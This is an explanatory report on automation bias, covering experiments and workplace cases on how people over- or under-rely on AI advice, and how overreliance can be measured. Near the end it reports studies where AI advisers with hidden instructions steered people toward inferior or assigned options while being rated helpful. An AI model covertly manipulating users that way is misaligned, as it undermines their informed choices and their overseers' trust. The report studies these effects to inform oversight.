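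To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates to screen 44 applications each for a software job, selecting candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They learned how accurate their AI was and received feedback on the first 12 applications, which did not count towards the results.

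The table covers the other 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Its figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's statistically adjusted effect.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
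| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the stronger AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, and followed more of their AI's advice. They were no more accurate, although their AI was right ten percentage points more often. This supports the claim that better advice reduces effort. However, recruiters with the stronger AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the time difference arose because recruiters with the weaker AI slowed down after being told it was often wrong. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal information did not differ reliably.

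The paper's main finding is that recruiters with the weaker AI made better decisions. On simple accuracy, the difference was about one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.5). It was larger, and on the edge of statistical significance, on a ten-point scale that also gave credit for confidence. Most of the benefit came from recruiters who reported considerable hiring experience.

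These results are not a reason for employers to buy worse software, because accepting every recommendation from the stronger AI would have given 85% accuracy, 11 points more than the recruiters achieved with it. The recruiters gave the applications less attention, but they also overruled the AI too often. They rejected about 26% of its recommendations when only 15% were wrong, so they rejected at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100.

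The recruiters believed they were doing an ordinary paid job, which makes their behaviour more realistic than that of most volunteers. But Dell'Acqua chose the cases, and the recruiters' decisions didn't lead to any interviews, so the study is still closer to a laboratory experiment than to workplace evidence.

### Paying for independent work

If accepting is the easy option, an employer could pay people more for working a case out themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, calculate how large the payment would have to be. Write *P*<sub>AI</sub> for the chance that the AI is right, *P*<sub>H</sub> for the chance that the person would be right, *g* for the reward for a right answer, *b* for the penalty for a wrong one, and *t* for the effort of solving the case. A person who cares only about the payoff accepts the advice when

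*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *t* / (*g* + *b*)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and a person values the effort of solving a case at 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept any advice that is at least 63% likely to be right. Accepting advice that is less than 80% likely to be right is overreliance, but it doesn't require misplaced trust, because the person can know the advice is worse and still gain by taking it. A bonus of *t* / *P*<sub>H</sub> for solving a case correctly, where *t* is the value of the effort and *P*<sub>H</sub> is the person's chance of being right, would remove this incentive. Here the bonus would be 1.25 pence.

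An experiment with 180 people recruited online compared two bonus schemes with a standard payment scheme, with 60 people in each. Participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images, choosing from 16 categories. For each image they saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or went to another screen to choose one themselves. The standard scheme paid 6 pence for every correct answer. The flat scheme paid 3 pence, plus another 3 if the person had solved the image themselves. The targeted scheme also paid 3 pence, but its bonus was 6 pence and was offered only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

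| Payment | AI's answer accepted without trying | Answers correct | Images finished | Correct images in five minutes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 | 17.0 |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer straight away. But under the flat bonus, many people chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the same answer as the AI. They did this at a rate of 45.4%, compared with 17.3% under standard pay and 31.8% with the targeted bonus. Some of them surely agreed with the AI, but participants also told the researchers that they had chosen to solve images for the money. An employer who counted how often staff chose to work independently would have seen a great improvement, partly because the count would include people who then entered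 the AI's answer anyway.

Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus raised accuracy, the flat bonus lowered it, and both effects were highly statistically significant. The differences are about one percentage point, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size in an ordinary comparison between two groups of 60 people, so the researchers' weighted test seems to have overstated the evidence. The same doubt applies to their most encouraging result, a rise from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people usually beat the AI.

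People who received the targeted bonus also reported more mental workload and finished fewer images than people on standard pay. Multiplying the averages suggests that they got about one fewer image right in the five minutes. The bonus would better suit work where avoiding errors matters more than clearing a queue. It also requires a well-calibrated confidence score to decide where to offer it.

### Who takes the blame

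Most employees have a salary and no bonus for each case, so blame may matter to them more than pennies. Blame affects what reviewers do after a check as well as whether they make one. Suppose a reviewer has looked at a case with two possible answers and thinks there is a chance *q* that the advice is wrong. Write *A* for the reviewer's personal loss from accepting wrong advice, *R* for the loss from rejecting right advice, and *k* for the effort of overriding the system. The reviewer does best to override when *qA* > (1 − *q*)*R* + *k*, which gives

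*q* > (*R* + *k*) / (*A* + *R*)

The numbers below are invented, but they show how much the threshold can move.

| Arrangement | *A* | *R* | *k* | Overrides when the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame for both mistakes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame, but rejections need a written reason | 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| Following the advice halves the blame | 5 | 10 | 0 | 67% |
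| Both of these | 5 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| Triple blame for accepting wrong advice | 30 | 10 | 0 | 25% |

In the fourth row, a reviewer who thinks the advice is three times as likely to be wrong as right will still follow it. More training would not help, because the reviewer already suspects the error.

The best evidence that official advice changes decisions in this way comes from the courts. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges there had long been able to see a score for the risk that a defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date. Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides?*. In June 2011, a new policy also recommended that judges not require defendants at low or moderate risk to post money bail to leave jail.

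The scores stayed the same and only the advice was new, so Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Part of this rise may have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the policy required them to consider them. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, although a score gives a judge very little information about them.

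Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible and the judge is blamed, but a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The court records are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because they record judges' decisions but not their reasons. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state expected of them, or followed it because that was the easiest option.

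The judges' greater leniency was not necessarily a mistake. Few people notice when a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble, so judges may have been too strict before, and sharing the blame could have corrected that. But judges would have the same protection from blame if the advice were wrong, which matters for automation bias.

Protection from blame also doesn't guarantee that people will use a tool. A researcher writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in another setting and found that judges routinely ignored a risk tool's recommendations. Some called it "useless" and "boring", and others did not know that their courts were supposed to use it. A risk score protects a judge from blame only if the people the judge answers to respect it, and *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges as using the scores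 to manage their own legitimacy under bureaucratic, legal and political pressures that may conflict.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The effort of overriding, *k*, depends on the design of a form or screen. The labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that this effort affects how many errors people correct.

A UK Home Office tool reportedly makes rejecting its advice more work than accepting it. The software, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends what officials should do next in immigration cases, including those of people facing removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. According to these reports, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not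 why they accepted one.

Campaigners argued that this would encourage officials to rubber-stamp the recommendations. The Home Office replied that the tool makes work more efficient by helping to prioritise cases, and that a person remains responsible for every decision. The campaigners' concern is reasonable, but the reports do not show how often officials accepted a recommendation they should have rejected, so the claim that the rule caused automation bias is unproven.

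Asking officials to explain why they rejected the software's advice discourages arbitrary decisions and helps developers find faults in the software. But an employer could get both benefits without making acceptance the easier choice by asking for a short reason either way, perhaps only for a random sample of cases. Staff could easily start pasting the same reason for accepting into every file, which is another reason to ask for few of them and read them properly.

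### When people override to protect themselves

Increasing blame to discourage people from accepting bad advice can also make them reject good advice. In the last row of the table, a reviewer who faces triple blame for accepting wrong advice will override advice that is 70% likely to be right.

Suppose 20 cases in a day are doubtful and the advice is wrong in 30% of them. A reviewer who accepts the advice in all 20 makes 6 mistakes, and one who overrides it in all 20 makes 14. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, blame that pushes reviewers to override makes decisions worse. In this example, overriding becomes the better policy only when a wrongly accepted case does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected one. That may be so if accepting wrong advice injures a patient and rejecting right advice only leads to another scan. Employers should therefore match the blame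 to the harm, including the harm from delay, instead of punishing the mistake that attracts the most publicity.

Managers may also blame the wrong person. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022), a study of people working with automated systems, concludes that users of a highly capable system may intervene too much and worsen the overall results. It also concludes that outside observers can overestimate how much the user contributed, and so hold users responsible for bad outcomes even when they were right to trust the system. A reviewer who expects to be blamed this way has good reason to override the system defensively.

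It is fairer to judge reviewers by whether they looked at the available evidence and drew a reasonable conclusion from it than by how the case turned out. Lerner and Tetlock also found this kind of accountability the most likely to make people think carefully. It takes more work than counting bad outcomes because somebody has to reread the case. A log of clicks can't replace that rereading, since people can open the right page without taking it in, and Holstein's participants learned to go through the steps without much thought to earn 3 pence.

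### Seconds per case

Blame and bonuses make little difference to a reviewer who has no time to check. Suppose that handling a case takes 30 seconds and a proper check adds two minutes. A reviewer with 800 cases in an eight-hour day has 36 seconds for each, which is enough time to handle them all but check only one in 20. To check one in five, the reviewer could handle at most about 530 cases. An employer can calculate this limit before introducing a system. If the expected caseload is higher, the employer is relying on the software, whatever its policy on human review.

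In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system to flag claims where the treatment did not match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses. A company doctor then signed the denials. According to internal documents that the reporters obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that staff signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

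Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from getting care. Patients have since sued, alleging that Cigna denied claims without the individual medical review it owed them.

The documents are strong evidence that nobody examined most of these claims individually, since no one can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. They are much weaker evidence of automation bias, because that would mean the doctors relied on the system when they could have checked, and the company may never have expected them to check. The reported times also don't show how many denials were wrong.

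The insurer in this case also saves money whenever its doctors agree with a recommendation to deny. Many reviewers have a similar conflict of interest. A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands wants the work finished, and a manager who approves an automated shortlist wants the job filled. In the checking rule, they bear all of *c* and perhaps very little of *L*, because the harm falls on a patient, a customer or a rejected applicant.

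One remedy is to give the review to someone whose pay, targets and manager do not depend on approvals. Auditors and safety inspectors work on this principle, though none of the experiments described here tested it for automation bias. Independence is unlikely to be enough by itself. Anthropic's paid testers had no obvious stake in the code and still approved most of the dangerous commands. An independent reviewer also needs a reason to care about errors and enough knowledge of the work to find them.

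In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the burden of overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on users, who must do it while pursuing their own goals. They want organisations that deploy agents to rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. These proposals are sensible, and rotation might also limit approval fatigue. But this is a position paper, and no workplace trial appears to have tested how different caseload limits or rotation schedules affect the number of system errors staff catch.

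### Alerts that clinicians ignored

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, is the clearest workplace example of an organisation changing how staff respond to AI. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI published a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red indicating a potentially serious problem. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the alerts.

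At first, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues coach them, gave them feedback on how they responded, and recognised those who used the tool well. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from more than a third to about a fifth. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it.

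The random assignment supports the claim that the tool, combined with coaching and feedback, improved care. It can't show how much the coaching and feedback contributed, because Penda introduced them together and did not withhold them from a comparison group. Clinicians would also have become more familiar with the alerts over time. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so it had an interest in a good result.

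Penda's problem was underreliance. Clinicians were ignoring advice that was mostly useful. Penda's success therefore does not show that peer support reduces automation bias, and this kind of feedback could increase it. A clinician who knows that colleagues are counting unresolved red alerts has a reason to change a good treatment plan until the light turns green. To detect this, Penda would have to measure how often clinicians followed mistaken red alerts and how often they missed problems that the tool had marked green.

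The study shows that busy clinicians will change how they respond to software when colleagues help them and they can see their own results. An employer could use the same methods against automation bias by showing reviewers which wrong recommendations they had accepted and which right ones they had rejected. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026), an opinion article, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people, and that convincing AI output may discourage professionals from asking each other for advice. Penda's coaching would have worked against that tendency, though the study was not designed to test this.

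### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act gives employers some responsibility for these conditions, but it addresses automation bias mainly through requirements on system design, which employers control least. Article 14 requires the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, usually the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

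The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations can check the Act's current text for the date that applies to their system.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of duties. Only providers have an explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where the provider does not set the caseload or decide who takes the blame. The Act also does not treat a design especially likely to produce automation bias as a reason to classify a system as high-risk. A provider could therefore warn clearly of the bias in its manual and still sell the system to an employer who allows overseers ten seconds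 per case.

Learning about automation bias reduced commission errors among Skitka's students, but they still made many, even without a backlog or a manager waiting for approvals. The duty to give overseers the necessary "support" could be more useful than awareness if regulators interpret it to include enough time to check. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* recommends that the technical standards for applying the law refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable for following those standards.

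Even the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, someone would need to know the right decision, and many decisions about jobs, benefits or asylum have no agreed answer. A high rate of accepting the system's recommendations doesn't prove bias either, because the system may usually be right.

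## How the gap between laboratory and workplace is measured

Employers seldom know which of a live system's advice is wrong, so they can't calculate how much their staff over-rely on it or compare that with a laboratory figure. Researchers have tried to work around this by analysing system logs, planting errors in real work, studying a system that went wrong by accident, and randomly choosing which workplaces get a system.

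### Logs of acceptance and review time

Many systems record whether staff accepted each recommendation and how long they took. These logs cover everybody, cost little to collect and don't interrupt the work. But they usually leave out whether the advice was right, and without that, researchers can learn almost nothing about automation bias from an acceptance rate.

Suppose a system advises on 2,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. One reviewer finds every error. Another pays no attention and rejects one case in 20 at random.

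| Reviewer | Advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 1,900 (95%) | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Rejects at random | 1,900 (95%) | 5 | 95 | 95% |

The log would show the same 95% for the best possible reviewer and for a useless one. With *e* for the advice error rate, *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance,

acceptance rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *u*) + *eo*

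A workplace log shows only how often people accept the system's recommendations overall. Even an employer who knew the system's error rate couldn't work out from the log how often people accept wrong recommendations or reject correct ones. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts leaves the same uncertainty.

Review times are a little more informative, because a very short one, such as the 1.2 seconds reported for Cigna's doctors, can rule out a proper check. But a long one doesn't prove that the reviewer checked properly, since they may have been answering the phone or looking without taking anything in.

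Logs become much more useful if the employer later learns the right answers, for example from biopsies or successful appeals. But people usually follow up only some cases. If a radiologist and the software both pass a scan as healthy, nobody orders a biopsy, and the missed cancer may go undetected for years. Omission errors are therefore especially likely to be missing from the data.

### Differences that pull in opposite directions

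Someone who can't measure overreliance at work might try to estimate it from an experiment, but would need to know how each difference between the laboratory and the workplace affects the result.

| Difference | Typical experiment | Typical job | Likely error in the laboratory figure for overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice error rate | High, often 15–50% | Usually much lower | Too low, because people who keep meeting errors stay alert |
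| Stakes | A small payment and no real harm | Harm to patients or customers, and blame | Too high, because carelessness costs participants little |
| Duration | Minutes or hours | Months or years | Too low if people gradually stop checking, too high if they learn the system's faults |
| Expertise | Often students or online workers | Trained staff | Usually too high |
| Competing tasks | Often only one task | Several tasks and interruptions | Probably too low |
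| Observation | Participants know that researchers will study their answers | Staff may not expect anyone to look | Too low |

The advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's mammography experiment and in half of those in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment. Both error rates would be alarming in a clinic. Nobody has measured how much most such differences between laboratory and workplace affect the results, so there is no correction factor to apply to laboratory results. We don't even know whether they are too high or too low overall.

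Some evidence suggests that laboratory studies overstate automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Most of the nine used either Amazon Mechanical Turk workers or people doing tasks that were not part of their jobs. The Mechanical Turk workers judged, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend, though they had no stake in the answer and no special knowledge of the subject. They also had a financial reason to finish quickly. In the studies where experts did realistic tasks, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

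This is a useful warning against applying figures from online workers to doctors or engineers, but it is less convincing as evidence that experts are safe from automation bias. A count of studies that "found" bias doesn't show how large the bias was, and a small study of experts can easily miss a real effect. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than diagnosing a present problem. The survey found only twelve papers whose participants were the kind of expert the system was meant for. Dratsch's radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and they still misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

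### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

When laboratory and workplace results come from different studies, the people and the cases differ as well as the setting. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided part of this problem by using the same cases in both settings. Over nine months, they mixed 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of a large urban hospital. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists. About nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session lasting about three hours.

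| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases called abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were obvious enough that all six radiologists found them in the laboratory. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

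Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses largely to the rarity of cancer. In earlier laboratory work, people searching for rare targets stopped looking sooner and became less willing to report something ambiguous. This is often sensible, since most ambiguous marks on a healthy population's scans are harmless. Errors in advice from a good system are also rare, so reviewers might miss them for the same reason. If so, an experiment in which 30% of the advice is wrong would make people look better at catching errors than they are at work.

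The study did not measure automation bias. The mammograms came with marks from computer-aided detection software, but the researchers did not compare correct marks with wrong ones. The laboratory and the clinic also differed in ways other than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew every answer was part of a test, and they were not also running a clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, and that this would have made the gap smaller. But people often try harder when they know someone is scoring them.

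A rough calculation suggests that reluctance to report cancer was only part of the cause. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to say that one of them is present. In its standard model, if radiologists with the laboratory's rates of misses and false alarms became reluctant enough to report cancer that their false alarms fell from 27% to 20%, they would miss about 17% of the cancers. Radiologists in the clinic missed 30%. The additional misses could come from shorter searches, fatigue or interruptions, although with only 50 cancers the difference could also be partly chance.

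A cleaner comparison would be nearly impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of the women in routine screening had cancer. Reproducing the clinic's 1% in a laboratory would mean asking them to read thousands of healthy scans. Even so, the study is the closest thing here to a direct measurement of the gap. Ordinary records would not reveal the gap because only about 3 in 1,000 women in the screening programme had cancer. At that rate, an 18-point rise in the miss rate would add only one missed cancer for every 1,850 women screened.

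### Planting errors in live work

Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could use seeded errors like theirs for routine audits. Planting the cases took considerable work because the researchers had to invent names and identity numbers, attach plausible histories and keep the false patients out of the official records. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, the system revealed that the case was part of the study. No radiologist reported recognising one beforehand.

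Some industries routinely test workers on cases whose answers are already known. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the US Transportation Security Administration, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray feeds that airport screeners watch. The share of these images that screeners spot is their detection rate, which the agency could not calculate for real weapons because it has no record of the ones they miss. US clinical laboratories similarly have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

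A threat image measures how well a screener finds weapons, but a screener might miss a weapon without relying on a machine. To measure automation bias, an organisation has to plant a case with wrong advice or a missing alert from the system, and show the same case to other reviewers who work without the system. Skitka's flight experiment made this comparison by including students who worked without the aid. An airport could do something similar by projecting the same weapon image into bags that software had cleared and bags it had not examined.

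Planted errors also have to look real. A projected weapon may have slightly different edges or lighting from a real object in the bag, and screeners who see enough projections could learn to recognise them. The detection rate would then partly measure their skill at spotting tests. As with training on failures, designers can plant only the errors they have thought of.

Planting errors can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. If a department handles 10,000 cases a month and the system is wrong in 200, adding 100 planted errors raises the error rate from 2% to nearly 3%. Staff may not notice so small a change, and Evans and colleagues thought the same of their own increase in cancers, from about 0.3% to 1%. But telling staff which planted errors they missed, as Kupfer and colleagues suggest, probably also trains them to expect more. That is good for safety, but the result then no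 longer applies to departments without such tests. Evans's radiologists had also given written consent, so they knew they were in a study, but not which cases belonged to it.

### A fault in child-welfare scores

Sometimes a system gives wrong advice by accident, and someone later identifies which advice was wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied one such case in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, at the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to send a report for investigation ("screen in"). From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on the county's records about the family. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool showed the case as a "mandatory screen-in", which a worker could reject only with a supervisor's approval.

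A fault in the tool made some database queries return zeros instead of a family's history, so some scores were wrong, usually by a little but occasionally by a lot. The researchers recalculated the score each family should have had. Their analysis covered 11,802 referrals and left out cases where workers had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the law required them to investigate.

| Cases | Share that workers sent for investigation |
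|---|---|
| All cases, before and after the tool | About 45% |
| Should have had the mandatory label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had the mandatory label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Displayed the mandatory label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Displayed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed a score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

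The workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Their decisions followed the risk scores more closely after it arrived. But among families with a displayed score of 11–15, they investigated those whose score was too low about twice as often as the others. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Later visits supported their judgement, as social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

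The workers seem to have avoided omission errors particularly well. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share regardless of the displayed score, even when the score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low.

The results for scores that were too high are less encouraging. Workers investigated 57% of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that label and 45% of cases overall. Outside the highest range of scores, they didn't clearly treat families with overstated scores differently from families with correct ones. The 57% is not an overreliance rate, because a family can need a visit for reasons the score leaves out. The caller's account may have justified many of these investigations.

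De-Arteaga and colleagues think three conditions at the hotline helped workers resist wrong scores, but they could not vary the conditions to test this. Workers could still open the original records, which contained the history that the tool had lost. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and staff who learned it with the tool might do worse. The workers also saw only a number, without an explanation that might have discouraged them from looking further.

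The fault was not random, a common weakness of natural experiments. It removed information about families who had a history in the records, which a worker might notice. The recalculated score was also a prediction and may have been wrong about the family. The same pattern would also have appeared if the workers had detected no errors but had decided mostly from the call and the records, giving the score only some weight.

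Researchers can also study only the faults they learn about, which excludes any that staff followed without anyone noticing. Allegheny County disclosed its fault and let researchers study it, but De-Arteaga and colleagues say such openness is uncommon. A similar study they cite, on mistakes in Maryland sentencing recommendations, found a less reassuring pattern. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but more often went along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

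### Randomised rollouts and tools that nobody uses

An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by randomly choosing which sites or staff get a new system. The groups should then be similar in other respects, and people are studied while doing their actual jobs. The Swedish mammography trial and Penda's trial in Nairobi both used random assignment. But a rollout usually measures overall results, such as the number of diagnoses, and these depend on how good the system is, how often people use it and how well they check it.

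The TRICORDER trial of a stethoscope with built-in AI shows how much usage can matter. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive the device, with training, or to continue as usual. The device recorded a patient's heart for 15 seconds and indicated whether the patient might have one of three conditions, including a common form of heart failure in which the heart pumps weakly.

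After 12 months, the practices with the device had not diagnosed more heart failure, and their diagnosis rate was 0.94 times that of the other practices (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). But they had recorded only 12,725 examinations with it among 701,933 registered patients. According to Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, use declined in some practices because the device added steps to the consultation and did not connect well with patient records.

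The effect of low use is easy to calculate. If people use a tool in a share *s* of cases and it changes the result by an amount *D* in those cases, the average change is

average change = *s* × *D*

At most 1.8% of the registered patients were examined with the device, and fewer if some were examined more than once. If these patients had an average risk of heart failure and the device doubled their rate of diagnosis, diagnoses across all patients would rise by at most 1.8%, an increase that the trial's confidence interval does not exclude. The trial therefore provides good evidence about the effect of giving practices the device, but very little about its effect on a patient who is examined with it.

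New heart failure diagnoses were nearly twice as common among patients whom doctors examined with the device as among those they did not examine with it, and diagnoses of irregular heart rhythms were three times as common. Some of the difference would have appeared with an ordinary stethoscope, because doctors chose whom to examine and presumably chose people with symptoms.

Low use can hide the benefit of a countermeasure when it is rolled out. Suppose that staff open an optional confidence display in 5% of cases, and that it cuts overreliance from 50% to 40% when they do. Across all cases, overreliance would fall by half a percentage point, and a manager could easily conclude that the display doesn't work. Low use also hides harm. A trial that finds no harm from an AI system that staff seldom open doesn't show that they would catch the system's errors if they used it every day.

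### Asking people whether the machine influenced them

Surveys are cheaper than any of these methods, but people are poor judges of how much a machine has influenced them. The clinicians interviewed after the knee-scan experiment, for example, denied that the AI had misled them.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with professionals in October 2026. Fifty analysts experienced in inferring cause and effect from data each analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. The work required four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, the researchers tossed a coin to choose which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts didn't know the agent had an assigned preference.

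On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it about half the time. Reversing its preference therefore changed the share who chose a given option by 72 percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

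The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so memory was not the problem. A manager reading these justifications would have seen competent reasoning and had no cause to suspect that a coin toss had helped to produce it.

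These results don't show overreliance as defined here, because neither option was wrong. Some analysts may have found the agent's arguments persuasive, which is a legitimate reason to agree. They may also have left the agent out because they were asked for their reasons, not the source of those reasons. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code, so this is a company's study of its own product, although the result doesn't favor the company. The method is valuable because it measures influence even when nobody can say for certain which advice was wrong, so an employer could use it for decisions about strategy or hiring.

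People can also be satisfied with advice that has made their decisions worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, published in September 2026, in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on financial questions, yet 76% to 87% of participants called them helpful. Comparing the ratings from before and after the conversation revealed the shift, whereas a satisfaction survey would have been misleading.

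### How many cases a study needs

A workplace study also needs enough wrong advice to measure. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a countermeasure reduces overreliance from 50% to 40%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. Write *a* for overreliance without the countermeasure, *b* for overreliance with it and *m* for the average of the two. The number of wrong-advice cases that each group needs is

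*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*a* − *b*)²

With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.45, this gives about 387. Cases with correct advice don't count towards the total, so the size of the whole study depends on how often the system is wrong. The last column below assumes 100 cases a day.

| Advice error rate | Wrong-advice cases per group | All cases per group | Days of work for one reviewer |
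|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 387 | 1,290 | 13 |
| 10% | 387 | 3,870 | 39 |
| 2% | 387 | 19,350 | 194 |

If 2% of the advice were wrong instead of 30%, a study would need 15 times as many cases to include the same number of errors. Someone would also have to establish the right answer in every case to know which advice was wrong. These requirements largely explain why experimenters plant so many errors and why so few workplace studies report overreliance.

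The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which they are not if each reviewer handles many of them. A careless reviewer is likely to accept wrong advice repeatedly, so 50 answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from 50 people. With *k* wrong-advice cases per reviewer and a correlation of *r* between one reviewer's answers, the number needed increases by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. For 50 cases each and a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so each group would need about 1,335 wrong-advice cases from 27 reviewers. At a 2% error rate, each group would have to review nearly 67,000 cases in total.

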